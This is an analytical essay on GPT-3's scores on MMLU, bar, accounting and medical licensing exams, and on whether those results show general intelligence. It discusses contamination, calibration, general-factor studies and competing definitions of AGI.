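A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The test-taker must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. GPT-3 came close to the best fine-tuned model on the original 273 schemas but scored only 77.7% on Winogrande, a larger and harder set on which people get 94%. It scored 82.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physics that Hendrycks later included in his definition of AGI. Brown and colleagues marked the Winograd and PIQA results as possibly affected by contamination, the presence of test material in the training data.

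Brown and colleagues did not ask GPT-3 for a letter on the multiple-choice tests. They compared how probable the full text of each option was as a continuation of the prompt. Longer options are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so on most tests the researchers used the probability per token. For the AI2 questions, OpenBookQA and RACE, they divided two probabilities:

P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:").

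The denominator is the probability of the option after the word "Answer:" without the question. Suppose that "water" has a probability of 4% after the question and 2% without it, while "limestone" has 1% and 0.1%. "Water" is more probable after the question, but "limestone" is chosen because the question multiplied its probability by 10 and that of "water" by only 2. Brown and colleagues used this method for these three tests because it gave higher scores on practice questions. Scores from their paper and from MMLU therefore differ in method as well as in subject matter.

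### Bar, accounting and medical exams

OpenAI's technical names for its models are the most reliable guide to which one a study tested. The original GPT-3 was "davinci". OpenAI then released text-davinci-001, a version tuned to follow instructions. The later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI trained on both text and code.

The names GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are easily confused in reports of results on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested text-davinci-003 and correctly called it GPT-3.5. A 2023 survey of language models in law, *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence*, lists the same experiment as a test of GPT-3. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) uses "GPT-3" for text-davinci-001.

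For accounting, Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues (2023), in *GPT as Knowledge Worker*, tested text-davinci-003 and several older models on material for the Uniform CPA Examination, the American accountants' exam. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, are unusual in having tested davinci itself, next to two GPT-3.5 models. The table combines the bar results of Katz and colleagues with those of the accounting and medical studies:

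| Exam | GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 | Early ChatGPT | Pass mark | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, multiple choice | not tested | 34.2% | 45.1% | 49.2% | about 60% | 68% |
| Accounting, questions without calculation | not tested | 29.9% | 55.1% | not tested | none | unknown |
| Accounting, official sample section | not tested | not tested | 14.4% | not tested | 75 on a 0–99 scale | unpublished |
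| USMLE Step 1, sample questions | 25.3% | not tested | 51.7% | 64.4% | about 60% | not given |
| USMLE Step 2, sample questions | 18.6% | not tested | 52.9% | 57.8% | about 60% | not given |

The multiple-choice part of the bar exam has 200 questions and typically counts for half the total mark. Most questions describe an invented situation that mixes relevant details with others meant to distract. Bommarito and Katz had earlier reported a higher score for text-davinci-003, 50.3%, on an older practice exam. That score came from the best of the many prompts and settings they tried, while the 45.1% in the table is an average. Even with the best prompt, the model's results varied widely by area of law. It got 63% in evidence, close to the students' 65%, but only 35% in criminal law, where students averaged 71%.

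OpenAI also gave the whole exam, including essays, to a model that its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies only as GPT-3.5. It earned 213 of 400 points, while GPT-4 earned 298. New York requires 266 to pass, and 270 is enough in most states that use the exam. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile of test-takers and GPT-4 at about the 90th. The percentiles are less reliable than the scores. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez, who placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys.

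Text-davinci-003 did much better on accounting questions that needed no arithmetic. The official sample section, on tax and business law, had 40 questions, 24 of which asked for an amount of money. The model usually got one, two or three of those 24 right. Bommarito and colleagues then wrote 208 multiple-choice questions that needed no calculation, and the model averaged 55.1% on them, or 57.6% with the best prompt and settings. There is no good human comparison, because the accountants' institute doesn't publish how many questions a typical candidate gets right. It publishes only pass rates, which ranged from 45% to 61% across the exam's four sections in 2022.

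The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was clearest in the medical results. On the sample questions from the exam board, davinci got 41 of 189 right, text-davinci-003 got 99 and ChatGPT got 115. On 200 further questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students, davinci got 37 right, text-davinci-003 got 71 and ChatGPT got 86. Gilson and colleagues describe davinci's performance as similar to chance.

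However, the method probably put davinci at a disadvantage. Gilson and colleagues gave it no solved examples and read its answer from the text it produced. A model not tuned to follow instructions may continue the list of options instead of choosing one. On MMLU, the testers gave davinci five solved examples and took the most probable letter as its answer. It scored 47.4% in college medicine, which suggests that it had more medical knowledge than Gilson and colleagues' test could detect.

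ChatGPT's scores on the US medical licensing exam depend heavily on how indeterminate answers are counted. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that it performed at or near the passing threshold on all three steps of the exam. In the standard multiple-choice format, it scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% when the researchers left out responses they judged indeterminate, and 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7% when they included them. The lower figures are the fairer comparison with the pass mark of about 60%, because a question still counts towards a student's score if the student gives no clear answer.

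Results from other countries also put GPT-3.5 slightly below passing. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* covers three sittings of the German medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is 60% and students averaged 76%. GPT-3.5 scored 58% overall and passed one sitting, while GPT-4 scored 85% and passed all three. The review *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* includes 26 studies of GPT-3.5. The model passed in six, failed in 15, did satisfactorily in four, and had an unclear result in one.

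GPT-3.5 did better on some exams for school and university students. OpenAI reported that it scored at about the 87th percentile in SAT reading and writing and about the 70th in SAT mathematics. On AP exams, it got the top mark of 5 in art history, psychology and environmental science, a 2 in chemistry and a 1 in calculus. On MMLU it scored 70.0%, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%.

### Exam scores in 2026

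Later models scored much higher than all of these results. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, three points below the expert estimate. Scores on medical questions from AMBOSS also rose, although each study used a different selection of questions. Davinci scored 18.5% in the study by Gilson and colleagues. In *Advancements in AI Medical Education*, GPT-3.5 scored 46% and GPT-4 scored 71%, while AMBOSS's human users averaged 54%. A newer version of ChatGPT scored 89% in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Medical Training*, where human users averaged 57%.

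By late 2026, the leading models were close to full marks on much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, whereas GPT-3 could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

Leading models now get nearly everything right on many individual tests, so evaluators often combine tests into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on an index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. These scores are points on a scale, not percentages. The order depends on which tests are included. On a different index, in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61.

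The remaining failures are often on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find simple and tested 18 models on them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in families of four similar ones, and the average for these five fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family. Across all 18 models, most wrong answers were on questions about pictures. For example, several models failed a question asking how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

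## What can an exam score show about a language model?

An exam score shows how often a test-taker chose the right answer to a particular set of questions. Examiners usually want to know more than that, such as whether a law graduate can advise a client. They can infer this from a person's score with some confidence, because human skills tend to be correlated. A language model's skills may be correlated differently, so the same score may not indicate the same wider ability.

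### Why exams work for people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A good result on one test is therefore some evidence of ability on the rest.

Psychologists distinguish *crystallised ability* (acquired knowledge) from *fluid ability* (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). A vocabulary test measures crystallised ability, but in people it is also evidence of fluid ability. People of the same age who grew up speaking the same language have met roughly the same words, so those who are good at working out meanings from context will have learned more of them. The inference fails for someone who has memorised the word list or who grew up speaking another language.

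Practice can raise a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. In other research, training with digits did not improve people's memory for letters. Anyone who saw only the score of 82 would badly overestimate that student's memory for other things.

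### A short program that passed IQ tests

A computer program can have a much larger gap between its score and its other abilities. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a student project of about 960 lines of code. The program looked for keywords such as "next" and "number" to identify the type of question, then tried a few fixed rules. Given 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it could find that each number is one less than double the number before it, and answer 65. For word puzzles, it searched a list of about 25,000 words. Asked for two letters that finish a word starting with "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt", it could find "re", which gives "wire" and "rent".

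The program scored above 100, the human average, on eight of 12 IQ tests. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96. A person had to retype most of the questions in a suitable format. The program could do only the few types of puzzle in its code, and for other types of question, such as pictures, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks that guessing would earn. It did worst on tests of general knowledge and language, whereas GPT-3 was better at facts than at calculation.

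In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) used the program to answer the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had proposed giving computers IQ tests. They argue that psychologists spent a century refining these tests for people, so the tests leave out abilities that almost everyone has. Completing a number series is a good indicator of general ability in people, but a program can do it with a few rules. Reading distorted letters takes people hardly any thought, yet it was hard enough for computers that websites used it to block automated programs. A programmer could build a machine that fails the questions people find easy and passes the ones they find hard.

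Unlike the Perl program, GPT-3 has no hand-written rules for its exam questions, and the same weights that answer them can also translate and write stories. But the Perl program shows that a score near the human average is not enough to establish what else a machine can do.

Exams may also miss things that a model does well. Ward A, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tests built around human interests greatly underestimate GPT models. In a sentence that mentions "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", predicting "capital" after "the" counts for as much in training as predicting "Kenya", but people test only whether the model knows the country. By this standard, even GPT-2 was better than people at its own task of predicting text. Ward A has a fair point that exams test little of a model's skill, but it matters less for AGI, because most definitions of AGI require abilities that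 people have and use.

### Knowing facts and applying procedures

GPT-3 scored 47.4% on MMLU's college medicine questions but only 29.9% on its elementary mathematics questions. This would be very strange in a person, since a student who had learned that much medicine would almost certainly have mastered elementary mathematics years earlier.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 picks up *declarative knowledge* (facts one can state) more readily than *procedural knowledge* (how to do something). They illustrate this with two prompts about the order of operations in arithmetic. When they gave GPT-3 the acronym PEMDAS, it correctly continued with "Parentheses Exponents Multiplication Division Addition Subtraction". When they gave it (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3. The correct answer is 4, and ignoring the parentheses gives 3.

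Two prompts are only an illustration, but the low scores in calculation-heavy subjects are consistent with them. The exam procedure probably increased the difference, because answering without written working hinders a calculation with several steps more than it hinders recalling a fact.

Applying rules is also hard in some subjects without numbers. In one of MMLU's law questions, a salesman ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. To decide whether he can recover damages, the test-taker has to know the relevant rules and also work out which of these facts matter under them.

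Hendrycks's team tried to improve a model's legal ability with more training. RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, scored 32.8% in professional law after fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions. It scored 36.1% when the team also trained it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before fine-tuning. This small improvement is a poor guide to what GPT-3 might have gained, because RoBERTa is over a thousand times smaller.

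### Confidence and accuracy

Someone relying on GPT-3 would want to know which of its answers to trust. One possible guide is its confidence, the probability it assigns to the option it chooses. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. Without solved examples in the prompt, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With examples, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. GPT-3's confidence was therefore some indication of which subjects it knew, but not a reliable one.

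Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the other half, but gets 70% of each half right. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. A stricter measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, groups answers by confidence, squares the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes the square root of the average. For this model, the error is 20 points. GPT-3's error in elementary mathematics was 19.4 points when it was given no solved examples.

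GPT-3 could give a wrong answer with very high confidence. Asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells (the body's non-reproductive cells) contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, arranged in 23 pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions. A student might make the same mistake, so it does not show that GPT-3 knew no biology. However, a user would have had no warning that the answer was wrong, and the exam score counts a confident error the same as a wrong guess.

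### Whether GPT-3 had seen the questions

Contamination makes a score less informative, and GPT-3 was at risk of it because people post many tests on the web. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left some of them in, and training the model again would have cost too much. They estimated the effect afterwards instead:

1. They flagged every test item that had a run of 13 words in common with the training text. An item shorter than that had to match in full.
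2. They treated the remaining items as clean.
3. They compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on the whole test.

For a quarter of the tests, they flagged more than half of the items. Most scores hardly changed on the clean items, and tests with more flagged items did not show larger changes. The researchers looked more closely at several tests:

| Test | Items flagged | What they found |
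|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 45% | 132 schemas were in the training text in a different format; the clean score was 2.6% lower |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | the training text included web pages that the question writers had used; the clean score was 3 points lower |
| QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP (reading) | over 90% | in the cases they inspected, the training text had the passages but not the questions and answers |
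| German–English translation | 25% | the matches were in one language, without the translation |

These drops look smaller than the differences behind them, because the overall score already includes the clean items. If a share *s* of the items is flagged, then

overall score − clean score = *s* × (flagged score − clean score).

If the 2.6% for the Winograd schemas is in percentage points, GPT-3 scored about 2.6 / 0.45, or nearly 6 points, higher on flagged items than on clean ones. For PIQA the difference is about 10 points. GPT-3 may have memorised the flagged items, or they may be easier. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop on PIQA. The researchers favoured the explanation that the flagged items were easier, but could not prove it.

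Memorisation could also go unnoticed if the clean items were easier than the flagged ones, because GPT-3 might then do equally well on both even though it had memorised answers to the flagged ones. The researchers considered this unlikely because so many of the differences in score were close to zero. Word matching also misses questions that appear in the training text in different words or another language.

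OpenAI's check did not cover MMLU, which came out after GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for indirect signs of memorisation. A model finds memorised text very predictable, so if memorisation explained the scores, GPT-3 should have done best in the subjects with the most predictable questions. It tended to do worse in them. The correlation between predictability and accuracy was −0.56 when the prompt included solved examples and −0.43 when it did not. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that most of the questions came from documents or websites that put the answers on a separate page.

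This is reasonable evidence against widespread memorisation, but the check used one average per subject, so it could miss a few memorised questions in each. Subjects also differ in how predictable their wording is. If mathematics questions use standard phrases, they would be predictable but hard for GPT-3, which could produce a negative correlation even if the model had memorised questions in other subjects.

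Contamination matters more for some questions than for others. If GPT-3 had read that human cells have 46 chromosomes, that would be ordinary learning, whether the sentence came from a textbook or an answer sheet. But if it had memorised the answer to a genetics calculation, it could give the answer without doing the calculation.

MMLU is more likely to be in the training data of later models. *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) lists such contamination and the effect of prompt format on scores among the problems with large question-and-answer tests, including MMLU. Gema and colleagues also later documented errors in MMLU's answer key. These errors affect strong models' scores more than GPT-3's. If one answer in twenty in the key were wrong, a perfect model would lose five points. A model that really gets 45% right would lose only about one point, because it would have missed many of those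 questions anyway and would sometimes choose the option wrongly marked as correct.

### Do models have a general ability?

Whether a model's exam results say anything about its other abilities is partly an empirical question. Researchers can treat models as test-takers and look for a single number per model, called a *general factor*, that best predicts its scores on all the tests. The stronger the correlations between tests, the more this number explains. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, it accounts for a share

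(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variation in scores. For five unrelated tests this is 20%, and for five perfectly correlated tests it is 100%. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, many of them made from MMLU questions. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the figure for humans. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, in an analysis that also allowed for a separate factor for knowledge and reading. Scores for knowledge of law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous subjects were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98 to 0.99, so a model that scored higher than another on law and ethics nearly always scored higher on health too.

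A correlation between models' scores in different subjects is compatible with GPT-3's uneven results. The correlation depends on how the models rank against each other, and every model could score lower in arithmetic than in medicine while the ranking stayed the same in both.

The study has several weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, but some of the remaining models may still be closely related. The median model had about 7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had objected in 2012 that machines have no natural population from which to calculate such correlations, and using models that people happened to upload does not fully answer that objection. None of the tests covered spatial ability, memory span or speed, and Ilić and Gignac consider their tests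 of fluid reasoning "at best, acceptable". The results therefore cannot show whether the general factor reflects reasoning or mostly acquired knowledge.

For this reason Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai are firmer, concluding that the evidence is stronger for artificial achievement and expertise than for artificial intelligence. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve *novel* goals. Bar and medical exams measure achievement because candidates study for them, and developers often train models on material that the tests cover.

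Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the general factor has changed as models have developed. He collected results for 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among those 19 models. Some of this is due to time, because newer models are better at nearly everything, just as height and vocabulary are correlated in a group of children of different ages. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation between tests was 0.71 and the factor accounted for 77% of the variation, which matches the formula for five tests.

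He also compared models from different periods. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the next six months. On a set of four tests, its share fell to 64% among models released after that. Krakauer argues that developers had been improving models at everything by making them larger, and then began to specialise. Newer models that reason at length before answering pulled further ahead on hard mathematics and science than on tests of recall.

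The evidence for this splintering is weak. The first two periods have seven models each and the last has four, too few for his statistical test. Where he could apply the test, it confirmed the general factor every time but never a second factor. His study also provides little direct evidence about GPT-3, since the weakest of the 19 models was Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023.

### Is knowledge part of intelligence?

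Many psychologists count acquired knowledge as part of intelligence, while the conclusion that models show achievement rather than intelligence depends on separating the two. The broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory include general and specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics, and Gignac and Szodorai include all of these in their diagram of intelligence. They also quote the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys, who defined intelligence as a person's whole repertoire of acquired skills and knowledge, along with the tendency to generalise from them.

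Their requirement of novelty is difficult to apply to knowledge. Their example of how a good intelligence test is scored is a question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having met the word. For such questions, novelty can only mean that the test-taker has not prepared for the test. GPT-3 arguably meets that condition on MMLU, because OpenAI trained it on general text before the test existed. If knowing what "ambiguous" means counts towards a person's intelligence, GPT-3's knowledge of medicine should presumably count towards its intelligence too.

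However, knowledge can count as an ability without being evidence of other abilities. In a person, a large vocabulary suggests good reasoning, because other people have met much the same words and learned fewer of them. GPT-3 trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge does not support the same inference. Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence for a similar reason. GPT-3's medical score is evidence that it knows some medicine, but measuring how well it reasons about an unfamiliar problem requires a different test.

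## Does GPT-3 meet the breadth-of-knowledge criterion?

GPT-3 meets the two lenient readings of the criterion but not the two strict ones. It could attempt questions in any subject, and on average it scored higher than random guessing and people with no special training. But its knowledge did not match an educated adult's in every major field, and it did not reach expert level in any of MMLU's 57 subjects. People still disagree about whether this makes it "general".

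### Attempting questions in any subject

The most lenient reading of the criterion requires only that a system can attempt questions on any topic. GPT-3 meets it even if the answers have to be relevant and in the system's own words. The best evidence is its score of 71% on TriviaQA, which is not multiple choice.

GPT-3's range was narrower outside English, which made up about 93% of the words in its training text. It was apparently much better at understanding Romanian than at writing it. OpenAI tested its translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. Given solved examples, GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English, about the same as the best specially trained system (39.9), but 21.0 from English into Romanian, where the best system scored 38.5.

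### Better than guessing and better than untrained people

GPT-3's average on MMLU was higher than both the guessing score and the untrained crowdworkers' score, so it meets the second reading. Rearranging the earlier formula for guessing gives the share of answers that a test-taker knows:

(score − 25) / 75.

The table applies this to GPT-3's results in groups of subjects and single subjects, next to the overall figures:

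| Test-taker or subject | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | 86% |
| Crowdworkers | 34.5% | 13% |
| GPT-3, all subjects | 43.9% | 25% |
| GPT-3, social sciences | 50.4% | 34% |
| GPT-3, humanities | 40.8% | 21% |
| GPT-3, STEM | 36.7% | 16% |
| GPT-3, US foreign policy (best subject) | 69% | 59% |
| GPT-3, college medicine | 47.4% | 30% |
| GPT-3, elementary mathematics | 29.9% | 7% |
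| GPT-3, college chemistry (worst subject) | 26% | 1% |

By this measure, GPT-3 had about twice as much knowledge as the crowdworkers and less than a third as much as the experts. Without solved examples in the prompt, its share fell to 17%, which was still higher than the crowdworkers' share.

The figures for single subjects are rough. College chemistry has only 100 questions, so a model that knew as much as 13% of the answers and guessed the rest could have scored only 26% by bad luck.

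GPT-3 could beat the crowdworkers overall while knowing almost nothing about several subjects because good scores elsewhere made up for them. An average allows a great deal of this. Suppose that a system gets 50% in 22 subjects and guesses in the other 35. If all subjects count equally, its average is

(22 × 50 + 35 × 25) / 57 = 34.6%,

which is still slightly above the crowdworkers' score. GPT-3 was less extreme than this, since even its STEM average was higher than the crowdworkers' overall score. But Hendrycks and colleagues report only that one overall score for the crowdworkers, so we can't tell in how many subjects GPT-3 beat them. It may well have lost to them in elementary mathematics, which covers multiplication, remainders and rounding.

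### What an educated adult knows in every major field

Elementary mathematics is also the clearest reason GPT-3 fails the third reading, which requires an educated adult's knowledge in every major field. Nearly all educated adults can multiply and round numbers, but GPT-3 did little better than guessing on elementary mathematics. The college chemistry score is weaker evidence, because many educated adults have forgotten their chemistry or never studied it.

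GPT-3 may have matched an educated adult in some other subjects. It answered 69% of the US foreign policy questions correctly, and many graduates would probably do worse. The MMLU paper gives no score for educated adults, so this comparison is a guess.

The scoring rules in *A Definition of AGI* allow a more specific estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not GPT-3, so the points below are estimated from GPT-3's results on other tests and those of its stronger successor, GPT-3.5.

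| Area (2 points each) | GPT-3's likely points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0 | It scored 82.8% on PIQA, where the rules require more than 85%, and there is no partial credit |
| Science | 0 | It was near chance in college chemistry, and even GPT-3.5 got only a 2 in AP chemistry |
| Social science | 0, possibly 1 | GPT-3.5 got the required 5 in AP psychology |
| History | 0, possibly 1 | GPT-3.5 got a 5 in AP art history, but the rules also call for questions with images |
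| Culture | 0 | GPT-3 could not search the web, see pictures or hear music, and GPT-4 also got 0 |

The best estimate is therefore 0 out of 10, and 2 would be generous. GPT-3.5's two relevant top marks probably do not apply to GPT-3. After correcting for guessing, GPT-3.5's score of 70% on MMLU implies that it could answer 60% of the questions without guessing, compared with 25% for GPT-3.

Two points would give GPT-3 only 2% of the score these rules require for AGI, and its total would almost certainly be lower than GPT-4's 27.

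An estimate of zero understates GPT-3's knowledge, because the rules give no credit for a near miss. GPT-3 was about two points short on PIQA. It also scored 85.0 on CoQA, which tests conversational question answering about a passage, and the rules for reading require more than 85. A zero means that GPT-3 fell short of an educated adult's level in each area, but a system trained on no text would also get zero.

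### Expert level in every subject

GPT-3 fails the strictest reading in all 57 subjects. Even in US foreign policy, it was about 21 points below the overall expert estimate.

One likely reason is that GPT-3 learned from whatever text was available, and people write far less about specialised subjects than about everyday situations. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve this. Research at the time suggested that a model ten times the size needs about five times as much data, and there might not be enough text on obscure subjects.

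Expert questions also tend to require several facts at once. One of MMLU's professional medicine questions describes a man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid gland and tied off several blood vessels. The test-taker has to say which damaged vessel explains this. It helps to know that the parathyroid glands regulate calcium, that they sit next to the thyroid, and which artery supplies them. If a model had an 80% chance of knowing each fact, independently of the others, it would know all three only about 51% of the time (0.8³). A model can therefore know most of the facts in a field and still be far from expert.

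GPT-3 also did worse at calculation because it answered without writing out its steps. No single person could meet the expert standard in every subject.

The Metaculus questions about AGI give other strict thresholds. GPT-3 misses those in both sets of criteria that Philosophy Bear quotes:

| Question | Threshold | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 90% on Winogrande or a similar test of ambiguous pronouns | 77.7% |
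| Weakly general AI | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | could not process images |
| Weakly general AI | explore all of Montezuma's Revenge from the screen | could not process images |
| General AI | at least 75% in every MMLU subject (since dropped) | below 75% in all 57 |
| General AI | 90% average on MMLU | 43.9% |
| General AI | two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | could process only text |
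| General AI | assemble a complicated model car | had no robotic abilities |

The MMLU and Winogrande thresholds are the most informative here because GPT-3 could take both tests in full. It fails the tasks with images, sound or robots because it processes only text, so those failures are not evidence about how much it knows.

### GPT-3's place in the Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues do not list GPT-3 in their grid of performance and generality, even in the September 2025 version. They place ChatGPT, which first ran on GPT-3.5, at the Emerging level, which means it performs at least as well as an unskilled person.

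GPT-3 probably belongs at the Emerging level too, though it is a borderline case. Its lead over the crowdworkers on MMLU fits the definition well. But an unskilled person with a pencil can add five-digit numbers and write a word backwards, and GPT-3 nearly always failed at both. These failures do not rule it out, because a system's level on the grid depends on how it does on most tasks.

The requirement for metacognitive abilities is harder to meet. GPT-3 could perform some new tasks after seeing examples in the prompt, which arguably counts as learning a skill. Morris and colleagues also want a system to ask for help when it needs it, but GPT-3's confidence was poorly calibrated and therefore a weak guide to when it needed help.

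Morris and colleagues write that Competent AGI, the level above Emerging AGI, best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, so an Emerging AGI is not an AGI in the usual sense. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that even the systems of around 2024 were Emerging on this scale. The level therefore covers a wide range of ability, and GPT-3 is near the bottom.

### Arguments that GPT-3 was general

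Some people think high thresholds are irrelevant, because generality means range and GPT-3 had a wide range. In an online discussion, one participant asked how GPT-3 could fail to be general, when its intelligence seemed more open to doubt. Someone else replied that an AGI should be able to do anything a human can, such as drive a car. The first participant answered with Alan Turing's remark that he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

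Turing's remark is a good reason to ignore driving. But GPT-3 also failed at tasks that need only text, such as adding five-digit numbers, so excluding physical tasks is not enough to show that it meets the criterion.

Agüera y Arcas develops this view further. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026. He argues that the first large language models were already general, though weak, because predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader range of abilities.

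A person, by contrast, can lose the ability to use words after brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clear separation between language and reasoning, and that users can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

This argument depends on what it means to master language. Predicting text perfectly would require arithmetic, because the text after "48 × 37 =" depends on the product. But a model can predict most text very well without being able to multiply, since few tokens are answers to arithmetic problems and training counts every token equally. GPT-3 was in roughly this position: it wrote fluent English but often failed to carry a 1 in arithmetic. Its fluency therefore did not guarantee the other abilities, although a model that predicted text much better would probably have more of them.

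Philosophy Bear sets a slightly higher standard, which is to make a reasonable attempt at almost any text task. Philosophy Bear considers this sufficient but not necessary, since most people who have ever lived could not read.

The essay's main example is a hypothetical model called the "Great Palm", not GPT-3. It would combine GPT-3's fluency with the question-answering ability of PaLM-540B, a larger language model from Google. Philosophy Bear thinks it would need only continuous learning, the ability to keep adding to its long-term memory as it reads, to be an AGI. Philosophy Bear says the argument may "in a sense" apply to GPT-3 alone, but does not rely on this.

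One objection is that such a model cannot see, hear or touch anything. Philosophy Bear answers with the example of Helen Keller, and adds that the model could do some tasks that normally require these senses if a user turned them into text, for example by writing out music as notation.

Keller's case shows that general intelligence does not require sight or hearing, but not that text is enough, because she still had touch, taste and smell. Philosophy Bear acknowledges that she could find her way through a maze that the model could handle only if someone described it. One could therefore require an AGI to have at least one sense. Philosophy Bear considers this arbitrary and accepts that the dispute is partly about definitions.

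Another objection is that there must be some text tasks that people can do and the Great Palm cannot. Philosophy Bear agrees but does not think an AGI has to do them all. If we met intelligent aliens, the average alien would probably fail at some things that the average human can do, and vice versa, yet both would count as general intelligences.

This defence is reasonable for a model with a few gaps, but it works less well for GPT-3. Philosophy Bear finds it hard to name text tasks on which the average person would beat the Great Palm with continuous learning. Such tasks are easy to name for GPT-3, and elementary mathematics is one. GPT-3 also lacked continuous learning, though a commenter on the essay doubted that this matters, since a person with amnesia is still generally intelligent.

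### Objections and replies

In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that GPT-3 has "unusual breadth, but it does not master a single subject", and suspect that people master several subjects but have less breadth. Agüera y Arcas could accept this because he thinks generality and level of ability are separate. For anyone who requires both generality and a high level of ability, the lack of mastery counts against GPT-3, although an educated adult does not need to have mastered every subject.

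Other critics argued that GPT-3 did not understand what it was writing about. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked whether GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI and concluded from their tests that it had a poor grasp of reality. They disclosed that they had designed their questions to be hard for language models, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and left out those it answered sensibly.

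Because of this selection, the results can show that GPT-3 makes such mistakes, but not how often. This is enough to refute the claim that GPT-3 could handle everyday situations reliably, but not the weaker claim that it could handle many of them.

A month earlier, the same magazine had published *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, whose full headline also describes the model as "completely mindless". Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, so by their definition a mindless system could be an AGI, and GPT-3's mistakes matter more than its lack of a mind.

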